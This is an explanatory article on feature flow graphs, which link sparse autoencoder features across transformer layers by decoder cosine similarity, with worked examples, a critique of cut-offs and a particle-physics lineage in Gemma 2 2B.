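# Feature flow graphs: linking sparse autoencoder features across the layers of a transformer

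## Sparse features, layers and the need to link them

A feature flow graph traces a concept through the layers of a language model. Its nodes are features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that often correspond to something a person can name, such as weddings or particle physics. Its edges join features that are at neighbouring points in the model and have nearly the same direction. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky et al., 2025) introduced these graphs, which are appealing partly because they can be built without any text, by comparing stored weights. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour through the computations inside it. It is still an open question how well edges found from weights alone predict the effects of altering the running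 model.

### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector $h$, a list of numbers, for each token. In Gemma 2 2B, the small Google model behind most of the experiments on flow graphs, $h$ has 2304 numbers and goes through 26 layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token alone. Both blocks add their output to $h$ and leave what was there in place:

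$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The output of layer $\ell$ is therefore the output of layer $\ell-1$ plus two additions, or "writes". (The equations leave out normalisation, which rescales the vector on its way into each block and, in Gemma 2, on its way out as well.)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this running sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel between all the layers. They pointed out that information a block adds stays in the stream unless a later block deletes it by writing its negative, and they saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. But information persists by default, which is the main reason to expect that a direction present after layer 23 will often be present after layer 24.

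The stream also has no privileged basis, because rotating every matrix that touches it in the same way leaves the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a single number in $h$, such as the 500th, to mean anything by itself, so researchers looking for concepts have to look for directions.

### Sparse autoencoders

There seem to be many more such directions than there are numbers in $h$. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model fits them in by making them nearly, rather than exactly, perpendicular. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still classes this as a hypothesis for large language models, though much work on features starts from it.

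A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network for recovering the directions. Researchers run the language model over a large body of text, record $h$ at one chosen place, and train the SAE to rebuild each recorded vector from a few entries of a large dictionary. Encoding and decoding take one line each:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

$$\hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

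The vector $z$ lists the activations of the features in the dictionary and is much longer than $h$. Row $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, together with the $i$-th entry of the bias $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$, gives feature $i$ a raw score. The rule $\sigma$ sets most scores to zero, and the result for feature $i$ is its activation $z_i$. Column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the feature's decoder direction, and the feature contributes $z_i$ times this direction to the reconstruction $\hat h$. Training reduces the squared distance between $h$ and $\hat h$ while keeping the number of active features low. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, call the dictionary entries "latents" to avoid suggesting that each one is a concept the model really has. Most other authors say "features", but the same caution applies.

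Three versions of $\sigma$ recur in the experiments. ReLU keeps positive scores and sets negative ones to zero. To make its activations sparse, researchers usually add a training penalty on the total activation, but this also weakens features that should be strongly active. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores at each token and zeroes the rest, so a feature can drop out merely because others scored higher. JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold $\theta_i$, keeping scores above it unchanged and setting those below it to zero, so the number of active features can vary from token to token.

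An SAE can reduce the penalty on total activation without becoming sparser by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder columns to compensate. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing every column at length 1, which also means that a decoder column represents only a feature's direction and $z_i$ only its strength.

In a toy example, a sparse autoencoder has three features and a two-dimensional input $h$. Its decoder directions are $d_1=(1,\,0)$, $d_2=(0,\,1)$ and $d_3=(0.6,\,0.8)$, its encoder rows are the same three vectors, and its biases are zero. For $h=(3.1,\,3.9)$, the dot products give raw scores of 3.1, 3.9 and 4.98. Plain ReLU keeps all three and reconstructs $(6.09,\,7.88)$, about twice $h$, because features 1 and 2 already sum to $h$ and feature 3 adds nearly the same vector again. TopK with $k=1$, or JumpReLU with a threshold of 4.5, keeps only feature 3 and gives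 $4.98\times(0.6,\,0.8)\approx(2.99,\,3.98)$, which is close to $h$.

A ReLU encoder could also turn off features 1 and 2 if every bias were −4. But the score of feature 3 would then fall to 0.98, and the reconstruction would point in the right direction but be only a fifth of the right size. This toy example exaggerates the problem, since training can rescale the encoder to partly compensate, but it shows why the newer rules separate whether a feature is on from how strongly it is on.

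### Comparing, removing and adding directions

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) distinguishes two ways of reading an SAE. The encoder view concerns which inputs activate a feature and how strongly. The decoder view concerns the geometry of the feature directions. Flow graphs use the decoder view.

Cosine similarity measures how close two directions are. For two vectors of length 1, it is their dot product. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. Suppose an SAE at the next layer contains the directions $(0.8,\,0.6)$ and $(-0.8,\,0.6)$. The similarity of $d_3$ to the first is $0.48+0.48=0.96$, and its similarity to the second is 0.

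A cosine similarity of 0.5 is large in a high-dimensional space. Two random directions in 2304 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, and the best match among 16,384 random candidates would usually stay below 0.1. A pair of features at 0.5 therefore needs an explanation other than chance, but because real dictionaries are not random, the similarity does not prove that the two features share a concept.

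To test whether a feature matters, researchers intervene on it. Ablation removes the feature's contribution from $h$ and runs the rest of the model on what remains. Laptev and colleagues write the operation with a rescaling factor $r$:

$$h \leftarrow h + (r-1)\,z_i d_i$$

Setting $r=0$ ablates the feature, $r=1$ leaves it unchanged and $r>1$ amplifies it. In the toy case, ablating feature 3 turns $(3.1,\,3.9)$ into $(0.11,\,-0.08)$. This remainder is the part of $h$ that the SAE did not reconstruct. It stays in the stream, so any information in it survives the ablation.

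Steering means adding or scaling chosen directions while the model generates text, to change the output. Adding $2d_3$ to the toy vector gives $(4.3,\,5.5)$. Adding a direction has an effect even if its feature was inactive, so steering can push a model towards a topic that isn't in the prompt.

### The same concept under different numbers

In Gemma 2 2B, one SAE for the residual stream after layer 24 has a feature with index 14548. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatically written descriptions of features, associates it with particle physics and the parameters of the Standard Model. The index is only the feature's column position in $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. If two columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are swapped, along with the matching rows of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and the matching biases and thresholds, the SAE produces exactly the same reconstructions with exactly the same training loss. Training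 therefore favours no particular ordering, and the random starting weights determine which one results. Feature 14548 at layer 23 is thus no more likely than any other feature there to concern particle physics.

In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) paired features at adjacent layers of Gemma 2 by index number. The weights of the paired features differed widely, and the error fell when they reordered the features to match.

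Two dictionaries often contain different features, even at a single layer, which is a bigger problem than having the same features in a different order. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, the runs shared just 30% of their features.

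In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, an older and smaller model. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a feature direction whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. The average chance of recurrence was about 0.75. The two studies used different models, sites and dictionary sizes, so the gap between 30% and 75% is hard to attribute to any one of these differences.

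This instability makes missing links between layers hard to interpret. If a feature at layer 24 has no counterpart at layer 23, layer 24 may have computed something new, or the SAE at layer 23 may just have divided the same region of the space differently. Findings by Gerasimov and colleagues somewhat reduce this concern. Features that recurred in almost no other run fired less often, and masking them did little damage to the reconstruction, even when the researchers masked four times as many of them as stable features.

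Finding a counterpart for feature 14548 is useful because SAEs trained one layer at a time don't show where the feature came from. There are at least two candidates. The residual-stream SAE at layer 23 has feature 9592, which Neuronpedia also links to particle physics, and the SAE on the output of layer 24's MLP has feature 11342, for theoretical physics and particle interactions. The concept may already have been in the residual stream and passed through layer 24, or the MLP may have created it or made a vaguer concept more specific.

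If feature 14548 continues feature 9592, counting them separately overstates how many concepts the model represents, and a researcher who wants to steer the model away from particle physics can intervene at layer 23 or earlier. If the MLP instead creates the concept at layer 24, an earlier intervention may have nothing to act on.

### Public dictionaries

Tracing a feature through a whole model requires an SAE at every layer, preferably at several places in each, and few groups have the compute to train that many. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind used more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Most work on flow graphs therefore uses features from Gemma Scope or from Llama Scope, a comparable suite by He and colleagues.

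| | Gemma Scope, on Gemma 2 2B | Llama Scope, on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 26, numbered from 0 | 32 |
| Residual stream | after the MLP's write | after the MLP's write |
| Attention | outputs of all heads joined together, before the final linear map | output of the attention block |
| MLP | output, after normalisation | output |
| Dictionary sizes available at every layer and site | 16,384 and 65,536 | 32K and 128K |
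| Activation rule | JumpReLU | TopK in training, then converted to JumpReLU |

Both suites also include transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single vector. Gemma Scope covers all of the 9B version of Gemma 2 and a few layers of the 27B version. Google has since released Gemma Scope 2 for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

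The site where attention SAEs are trained determines whether their features can be compared with residual stream and MLP features by dot product. Before the final linear map, Gemma's attention output has 2048 numbers, while the residual stream and the MLP output have 2304, and a dot product between vectors of different dimensions is undefined. Laptev and colleagues therefore had to train their own attention SAEs for Gemma, on the attention output just before it joins the residual stream. They later suspected that these SAEs were not trained well enough, which could affect any claim about how much attention contributes to a lineage.

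### What a link would have to show

A high cosine similarity between feature 9592 at layer 23 and feature 14548 at layer 24 means that their decoder weights point in similar directions, but the two features need not fire together. Activation depends on the encoder, which in both suites starts as a copy of the decoder but can diverge from it during training, so two features can write in similar directions and still respond to different text.

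Two features can fire together without meaning the same thing. For example, a feature for particle physics and a feature for laboratory measurements would often be active in the same sentence of a physics paper. Automatic descriptions help to compare features, but they summarize the inputs that activate a feature and can be wrong or too broad.

Another question is whether changing one feature changes the other. Two features may agree in both activity and meaning because each responds to the same word, with no influence between them. Or the earlier feature may influence the later one but not be necessary for it, if layer 24 writes the concept again after someone removes it at layer 23. Telling these cases apart requires an intervention such as ablation or steering. Even a successful intervention is limited evidence, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats changing a behaviour this way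 as a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism that produces it.

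## How a flow graph is built from decoder directions

Building a flow graph requires a rule for matching features at different points in the model. Two features are compared by taking the dot product of their decoder directions. Most of the method is deciding which pairs to accept and how to join them into a path.

### One-to-one matching

The forerunner of flow graphs is SAE Match, which Balagansky and colleagues proposed in October 2024. They assumed that the dictionaries at two neighbouring layers contain mostly the same features in a different order, and they looked for the reordering that brings the two sets of weights closest together. For decoder columns $a_i$ at layer A and $b_j$ at layer B, this means finding the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the smallest total squared distance:

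$$\min_{\pi}\sum_i \lVert a_i-b_{\pi(i)}\rVert^2$$

Each squared distance equals $\lVert a_i\rVert^2+\lVert b_{\pi(i)}\rVert^2-2\,a_i\cdot b_{\pi(i)}$. The squared lengths add up to the same total under every pairing, so the best pairing is the one with the largest sum of dot products. When all columns have length 1, it is also the one with the largest sum of cosine similarities. Finding the best pairing is a linear assignment problem, like giving each worker one job at the lowest total cost, and standard solvers exist for such problems.

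Balagansky and colleagues usually compared encoder rows and biases as well as decoder columns. Between layers 19 and 20, decoder columns alone worked about as well as decoder and encoder together, while encoder rows alone worked badly. This is a practical reason to build flow graphs from decoder directions only.

A column of length 1 carries no information about scale. Vectors in the residual stream tend to grow with depth, and Balagansky and colleagues observed that the JumpReLU thresholds $\theta$ grow with them. They therefore "fold" the thresholds into the weights:

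$$W'_{\mathrm{enc}}=\mathrm{diag}(1/\theta)\,W_{\mathrm{enc}},\qquad b'_{\mathrm{enc}}=b_{\mathrm{enc}}/\theta,\qquad W'_{\mathrm{dec}}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathrm{diag}(\theta),\qquad \theta'=1$$

Folding does not change the SAE's output. In the earlier toy example, feature 3 had the direction $(0.6,\,0.8)$, a raw score of 4.98 and a JumpReLU threshold of 4.5. Folding lengthens the direction to $(2.7,\,3.6)$ and shrinks the score to about 1.107, so their product is still about $(2.99,\,3.98)$. The column's length now equals the feature's strength when it switches on. The dot product of two folded columns is $\theta_i\theta_j$ times their cosine similarity, so features with high thresholds count for more in the total.

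It is unclear how much folding helps to find the right pairs. Folded matching gave a lower error on folded weights, but it is designed to minimise that error. Better evidence came from a language model that compared descriptions of the paired features and rated more pairs as alike after folding. Laptev and colleagues later found that, for one pair of layers, folding had almost no effect on the permutation unless they also included the encoder biases. In their test, folding was mainly useful for rescaling activations between SAEs.

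Balagansky and colleagues also used the matches to skip a layer. They encoded the layer $t$ vector with that layer's SAE, reordered the activations according to the permutation, decoded them with the SAE of layer $t+1$, and ran the rest of the model on the result. From layer 10 onwards, this made the model's predictions only slightly worse. But passing on the layer $t$ SAE's own reconstruction worked equally well in the later layers and better in the early ones. The test therefore shows that the matched columns can stand in for the originals, but not that matching captures anything the skipped layer would have added.

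Before layer 10, the matches were poor, and the language model judged almost no pairs to have the same meaning. Balagansky and colleagues attributed this mainly to uneven sparsity. The SAEs they used average 141 active features per token at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4, and SAEs with more even sparsity did give better reconstructions. But the averages stay between 68 and 83 from layer 5 to layer 24, so uneven sparsity can't fully explain the poor matches at layers 5 to 9. Balagansky and colleagues also suggested that early features may mix several meanings, which would make short descriptions of them unreliable.

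### Choosing the nearest direction

A permutation matches each feature to exactly one feature in the next layer, so it fits poorly when a broad feature splits into two narrower ones or when a layer creates a feature with no earlier counterpart. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledged that some features do not match one to one.

Laptev and colleagues, whose method appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, dropped the constraint. They take the decoder direction $f$ of a feature at point A and pick the feature at point B whose direction $d_k^{(B)}$ has the largest dot product with it:

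$$j=\arg\max_k\; f\cdot d_k^{(B)}$$

Because all the directions have length 1, this is the feature with the highest cosine similarity. Several features at A may pick the same feature at B. The general form keeps the $k$ best candidates for each feature:

$$T^{(A\to B)}=\mathbb{I}_{x>0}\!\left(\mathrm{top}_k\!\left(W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(A)\top}W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(B)}\right)\right)$$

The matrix product inside the brackets contains every dot product between the two dictionaries. The operation $\mathrm{top}_k$ sets all but the $k$ largest to zero, and the indicator $\mathbb{I}_{x>0}$ turns the remaining entries into ones. Laptev and colleagues mostly use $k=1$. For two dictionaries of 16,384 features, the product has about 268 million entries, which a modern graphics processor can compute quickly.

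The following cosine similarities between two later features $x$ and $y$ and two earlier features $p$ and $q$ show the difference from a permutation.

| | $p$ | $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| $y$ | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Choosing the nearest direction links both $x$ and $y$ to $p$, which is the desired result if $p$ had split in two. A permutation can only pair $x$ with $p$ and $y$ with $q$, for a total of 1.0, or $x$ with $q$ and $y$ with $p$, for a total of 1.2. The second pairing has the larger total, so $x$ is matched with $q$, a poor predecessor, instead of $p$, the obvious one.

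A more cautious rule links two features only when each is the other's nearest neighbour. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which applies SAEs to language models after some of their weights are removed, mainly uses this rule to count matching pairs. In the example, the rule would keep the link between $x$ and $p$ and leave $y$ with no match. It works well for counting the features that two dictionaries share, but a flow graph should be able to show a split.

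Laptev and colleagues compared their rule with permutations, using the SAEs after layers 14 and 15. They encoded a vector at layer 14, moved each activation to the matching feature at layer 15, and decoded the result with the layer 15 SAE. They then measured how much of the variance of the real layer 15 vector this prediction explained. A single nearest match per feature explained more of the variance than every version of the permutation, and more than variants that kept more than one match. One of these variants, which kept two matches and used folded weights, also did better than the permutation.

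Part of this advantage follows from the definition, because every feature gets its own best partner and the average cosine similarity therefore can't be lower than under a permutation. The reconstruction could still have been worse, since several layer 14 features may pass their activations to the same layer 15 feature and make it far too strong, but this did not cancel the gain. However, the test covers only one pair of layers in the middle of the model. Explained variance is also dominated by large activations, so many individual links could be wrong without affecting it much.

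### Scores for three possible sources

A feature at the output of a layer could owe its direction to the previous residual stream ($R$), the MLP output ($M$) or the attention output ($A$), and Laptev and colleagues compare it with the dictionaries for all three. The score for each source $P$ is the highest cosine similarity in its dictionary:

$$s^{(P)}=\max_k\; f\cdot d_k^{(P)},\qquad P\in\{R,M,A\}$$

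They read the combination of scores as a hint about where the feature came from.

| $s^{(R)}$ | $s^{(M)}$ and $s^{(A)}$ | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| high | both low | translated: the feature was already in the stream and passed through |
| high | at least one high | processed: the feature was there, and a block modified it |
| low | at least one high | newborn: a block may have created it |
| low | both low | not explained by the nearest direction alone |

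A source can score low even when it matters. If a target direction is an equally weighted sum of $n$ perpendicular directions, its cosine similarity with each is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.5 for four directions and 0.25 for sixteen. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, for the case of a feature already in the stream and an MLP feature. Each may point in a very different direction from the target, yet together they can push the stream into the region where the target feature activates. A score may also be low simply because the earlier dictionary is missing a feature.

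Because the scores depend on the weights alone, calling a feature "translated" is a statement about two dictionaries and not about any particular text.

This method requires the dictionaries to share a vector space, so their coordinates must have the same meaning as well as the same number of dimensions. Successive points in the residual stream meet this condition because each block adds to the existing vector. The MLP output does too, because Lieberum and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope MLP SAEs on the output after normalisation, which is what the MLP adds to the stream.

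The attention SAEs in Gemma Scope do not meet this condition, so Laptev and colleagues trained their own at every layer, following the Gemma Scope recipe. They could in principle have converted the existing decoder directions into directions in the stream by applying attention's final linear map and the fixed weights of the normalisation that follows it. Each direction would have a definite counterpart in the stream, because the part of normalisation that varies from token to token changes only the length of a contribution. But the existing SAEs were trained to reconstruct the vector before the linear map, so their mapped directions might not be the best dictionary for the stream.

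### From single matches to a graph

Laptev and colleagues usually match backwards, from a feature to its possible sources. They argue that this shows where a feature came from, whereas forward matching shows where a feature goes and is less useful for finding new ones. In the small table above, both $p$ and $q$ have $x$ as their nearest later feature, so forward matching never reaches $y$. Backward matching gives $y$ a predecessor and a score, which would be low if $y$ were new.

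The graphs can also extend forward from the starting feature. For steering, Laptev and colleagues build them in both directions, since intervening at earlier or later layers may be useful.

Feature meanings change a great deal over the depth of a model, which makes distant layers difficult to compare directly. The method therefore matches features only between neighbouring layers and composes the results. When each feature has a single match, this means following the matches from one layer to the next. Residual feature 14548 at layer 24, for example, leads to 9592 at layer 23, then to 11460 at layer 22, and so on down to layer 0. MLP and attention features join this path as side branches at the layers where their scores are high enough.

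Chaining can follow a direction that turns gradually, but the turns add up. Suppose every step has a cosine similarity of 0.9, an angle of about 26 degrees. If each turn is perpendicular to the earlier ones, the similarity between the two ends is $0.9^n$ after $n$ steps and falls below 0.5 at the seventh. If the turns all go the same way, the two ends are more than a right angle apart after four steps. A path may thus connect two unrelated directions even when every edge has a high cosine similarity. Balagansky and colleagues found that composed permutations drift away from directly computed ones as the distance between layers grows.

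A nearest direction always exists, even if it is far away, so a path never ends without a cut-off. For their steering graphs, Laptev and colleagues cut the graph at layers where $s^{(R)}$ is below 0.5 and drop MLP and attention features that score below 0.15. For their particle-physics graph, they drop MLP features that score below 0.25. They also state that the meaning of "high" and "low" in the four readings depends on the layer, so these numbers are working settings rather than universal thresholds.

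### How far the cut-offs are from chance

One way to judge a cut-off is to ask what similarity an unrelated dictionary would produce. Take a fixed direction $f$ in $d$ dimensions and a random unit vector $u$. Rotating the space so that $f$ lies along the first axis turns $f\cdot u$ into the first coordinate of $u$. The squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square has an average of $1/d$. The cosine similarity therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of

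$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2304}}=\frac{1}{48}\approx 0.021$$

In this many dimensions its distribution is very close to a normal curve. The best of 16,384 candidates will typically lie near the value that a single candidate exceeds with probability 1 in 16,384. For a normal curve that value is about 3.84 standard deviations above the mean, so

$$s_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{3.84}{48}\approx 0.08$$

Every cut-off is well above this level. Under the random model, the probability that a dictionary contains even one direction with a similarity of 0.15 to a given feature is below 1 in 100 million.

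Two directions can be far more similar than chance would predict without being nearly identical. The square of their cosine similarity is the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other, and this share is small for the lower cut-offs.

| Cosine similarity | Where it occurs | Standard deviations from 0 | Share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | typical best match in a random dictionary | 3.8 | 0.6% |
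| 0.15 | cut-off for MLP and attention features in steering graphs | 7.2 | 2% |
| 0.25 | cut-off for MLP features in the particle-physics graph | 12 | 6% |
| 0.50 | cut-off for residual features in steering graphs | 24 | 25% |
| 0.70 | common cut-off between SAEs with different seeds | 34 | 49% |

An MLP feature can therefore stay in a steering graph even when it accounts for only about a fiftieth of the target's direction. That may be a real contribution, but it is too small to justify calling the two the same feature.

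The calculation also underestimates how similar unrelated features are, because SAEs learn from activations that favour some directions over others. The effect could be large. For illustration, if the decoder directions were spread evenly over only 660 dimensions instead of 2304, the best of 16,384 random candidates would reach a similarity of about 0.15, and over 240 dimensions about 0.25. These figures are not measurements of Gemma's dictionaries, but Lieberum and colleagues think that many of the more than 30 million features in Gemma Scope overlap, and *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a link between how crowded a feature's surroundings are and how reliably it recurs across training runs. A fair baseline for a flow graph would need pairs of real features known to be unrelated.

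The 0.5 cut-off seems high enough to avoid this problem, since a dictionary would reach it by chance only if its directions were confined to about 50 dimensions. It is still lower than the 0.7 that Gerasimov and colleagues require to count two features at the same layer as the same. A lower cut-off is reasonable between layers, where a feature may change, but it makes a cross-layer match a weaker claim than a same-layer one.

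Features with similar directions do not always have similar effects on the model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested this with pairs of features from differently seeded SAEs, mostly on the image model DINOv2. At one DINOv2 layer, 12% of matched pairs had sufficiently close effects on the output, compared with 70% at a later layer where the dictionary was half as wide. The share was 41% for SigLIP, which relates images to text. None of the 3,200 pairs that matched a feature to one in an SAE with a random decoder met the same standard. Similar directions therefore help predict similar effects, but how much they help depends heavily on the model and the layer.

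### The particle-physics graph

The best-documented flow graph starts from the particle-physics feature at layer 24. Laptev and colleagues write it as 24/res/14548, which gives its layer, location (here the residual stream) and index. Tracing it back to layer 0 and forward to layer 25 gives one residual feature per layer. Some are listed below with shortened Neuronpedia descriptions.

| Layer | Residual feature | MLP feature scoring at least 0.25 |
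|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14403: neglect or care in families | 12987: punctuation and dialogue |
| 2 | 12939: numerical data from surveys | none |
| 4 | 11935: particle physics | none |
| 5 | 14558: mathematical notation | none |
| 6 | 2452: detection of dark matter | none |
| 7 | 16335: particle-physics measurements | 6110: datasets and classification |
| 11 | 7614: W and Z bosons | none |
| 16 | 10649: particle-physics experiments | none |
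| 17 | 8130: gauge bosons | 8454: gauge theories |
| 21 | 14511: fundamental physics | 594: technical classifications, performance metrics |
| 23 | 9592: particle physics | 6936: theoretical physics |
| 24 | 14548: particle physics, Standard Model | 11342: theoretical physics |

From layer 8 to layer 16, no MLP feature reaches the cut-off, and Laptev and colleagues report high residual scores after layer 7. Under their scheme, the feature is simply translated through these layers. But at layers 7 and 17, the MLP scores are much higher than the residual ones.

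At layer 7, the feature 7/res/16335 has $s^{(M)}=0.82$ with the MLP feature for datasets and $s^{(R)}=0.30$ with the dark-matter feature at layer 6. When these scores are squared, the MLP direction accounts for 67% of the feature's direction and the earlier residual feature for 9%. At layer 17, the feature 17/res/8130 has $s^{(M)}=0.79$ and $s^{(R)}=0.48$, which correspond to 62% and 23%.

Laptev and colleagues class both features as processed, meaning that the MLP added something to a feature that was already there. Under the 0.5 cut-off used for their steering graphs, both residual scores would count as low, and both features would be classed as newborn. The same cut-off would end the backward path at layer 17, because a score falls 0.02 short, and would remove everything before that layer from the lineage. The two treatments are compatible because Laptev and colleagues allow different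 thresholds at different layers, but this means that the layer where a concept first appears in a flow graph can depend on the chosen cut-off.

For layer 17 their reading is fairly plausible, since a score of 0.48 is substantial and both residual features concern particle physics. It is more doubtful for layer 7, because the link to layer 6 may just be the best of a poor set of candidates, and every earlier step in the path depends on that link. Still, dark matter and particle physics are related subjects, which would be a surprising coincidence if the match were meaningless.

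The indices and scores come directly from the weights. Laptev and colleagues inferred how the concept developed by reading the feature descriptions, and they present their account as a hypothesis. They suggest that the early path concerned science and experiments in general, that the MLP at layer 7 introduced a somewhat new theme and perhaps replaced the vague idea of experimentation, and that the MLP at layer 17 added gauge theory. They suggest the path then moves from measurements and data towards theory. They interpret another graph in the same way to explain why steering with a feature for London produced text about fashion.

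Some of the descriptions fit this account badly. The path begins with a feature for neglect and care in families, which has no evident connection to physics, and later passes through a feature for mathematical notation between two features for physics topics. The description of 7/mlp/6110 does not mention physics, although the feature's direction is very close to that of a feature for particle-physics measurements. Laptev and colleagues also describe the MLP features from layer 20 to layer 24 as more theoretical than the residual features they join. That fits the layer 22 feature for gauge symmetries, but not the layer 21 feature for technical classifications and performance metrics. Short automatic descriptions are also broad enough to fit several accounts of the path, especially if the reader already knows where it ends.

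The graph keeps both candidate sources for feature 14548, one in the previous residual stream and one in the MLP output. It has no attention features with descriptions to compare, because Neuronpedia had no descriptions for the newly trained SAEs. Finding out which candidate is active when feature 14548 fires requires running the model on text.

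## Whether linked features are active together

Running a model on text shows which features fire on the same tokens. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, built a graph from this kind of evidence four months before flow graphs appeared, without using decoder directions. They ran GPT-2 small on 10 million tokens from a public text collection and recorded the activations of 24,576 SAE features in the residual stream at each of its 12 layers. They then measured joint activity for every pair of features in adjacent layers, more than 6 billion pairs.

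### Graphs built from activity

Balcells and colleagues used four measures. The last column of the table shows each measure's value when an earlier feature fires on 100 tokens and a later feature fires equally strongly on 50 of those tokens and no others.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | how closely the two activations rise and fall together | about 0.71 |
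| Jaccard similarity | tokens where both fire, divided by tokens where at least one does | 0.5 |
| Sufficiency | share of the earlier feature's tokens on which the later one also fires | 0.5 |
| Necessity | share of the later feature's tokens on which the earlier one also fires | 1 |

For every measure except Pearson correlation, a feature counts as active only where it reaches at least 20% of its own maximum.

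Rare features are a problem for all four. Even with 10 million tokens, 86% of the feature pairs between layers 4 and 5 fired together ten times or fewer, and a correlation based on so few tokens can easily be due to chance. However, using 100 million tokens hardly changed the correlations on average.

Balcells and colleagues call a feature "passed through" if its correlation with some feature in the next layer is at least 0.95. To choose this threshold, a person read the descriptions of feature pairs near a trial value, judged whether they meant the same thing, and adjusted the value accordingly. One chain of features for panic and alarm runs from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. But more than half of the features at each layer appeared or disappeared, and the share rose to 80% in the later layers.

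A feature can count as "disappeared" even when a later feature covers some of its uses. The earlier feature in the table has a successor that covers half of its uses, but it would count as disappeared because their correlation is 0.71. So would any feature that splits into two equal halves. Balcells and colleagues checked whether the missing features remained in the part of the next layer's vector that the SAE did not reconstruct. They found no sign of this and suggested that the features may have split or merged.

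They also found combinations of features that resemble logic gates. If two earlier features are each active on 99% of the tokens where a later feature fires, both must be active on at least 98% of them, which looks like an AND. For example, a layer 2 feature for Estonia has two such neighbours at layer 1, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. Sufficiency gives the OR cases, such as a layer 1 feature for the word "Life" that almost always fires when either of two narrower layer 0 features does. These combinations meet only part of the definition of a gate. A real AND would also require the Estonia feature to fire whenever both its neighbours do, which necessity does not measure, and a real OR would require the "Life" feature to stay silent when both its neighbours are silent.

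In *Analyzing how SAE features evolve across a forward pass*, Balcells and colleagues ran standard algorithms that look for communities, groups of nodes with unusually strong links to one another. Many communities were simple chains with one feature per layer. In others, a broad feature led to narrower ones. They found these cases by counting which earlier feature was most often active when a given feature fired. For example, a layer 2 feature for "evidence" fires in legal, economic and scientific text, while a layer 4 feature in the same community specialises in evidence presented in court. Some communities were less coherent, including one that combined the names Allen and Adams.

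Comparing when features are active can also expose bad descriptions. An automatic description linked one layer 0 feature to padding and cushioning. The feature's correlation of 0.99 with a layer 1 feature for flat objects looked odd, and its top tokens turned out to be "pad" and "pads". Some of the strange steps in the particle-physics graph may also be due to errors in the descriptions rather than in the matches.

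Balcells and colleagues also briefly tried decoder cosine similarity. They dropped it after unpromising early results, noting that the organisation of the residual stream might drift over several layers and that comparing weights ignores the data. Laptev and colleagues judged the measure much more favourably.

### Sorting features by their active predecessors

To check their cosine scores against activity, Laptev and colleagues took 250 samples from each of four datasets: general web text (FineWeb), simple synthetic stories (TinyStories), mathematical text (AutoMathText) and Python code. They picked five random tokens from each sample, 5,000 in total, and examined every residual feature active on those tokens at every layer of Gemma 2 2B.

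The target feature has three matched predecessors, one each in the previous residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output. Each can be active or silent on the token, which gives eight combinations. If only the residual predecessor is active, the target goes into the group "From RES". If only the MLP and attention predecessors are active, the group is "From MLP & ATT", and if all three are silent, it is "From nowhere".

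If cosine similarity predicts which features are active together, the scores should differ between groups. Laptev and colleagues compared every pair of groups with a Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether values in one group tend to rank above those in the other. They ran the tests for each dataset and layer and counted those with $p<0.001$. "From MLP" and "From MLP & ATT" differ only in whether the attention predecessor is active, and their attention scores differed in 100% of the tests. A plot of the scores also shows high MLP scores and low residual scores for targets in "From MLP". The weights therefore carry information about which features are active together.

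The size of the effect is harder to judge. The same two groups also differed in their MLP scores in 72% of the tests and in their residual scores in 67%, although the MLP predecessor is active in both groups and the residual predecessor is inactive in both. A significance test on a large sample can detect very small differences. A common feature can also enter the sample many times with identical scores, so the observations are not independent.

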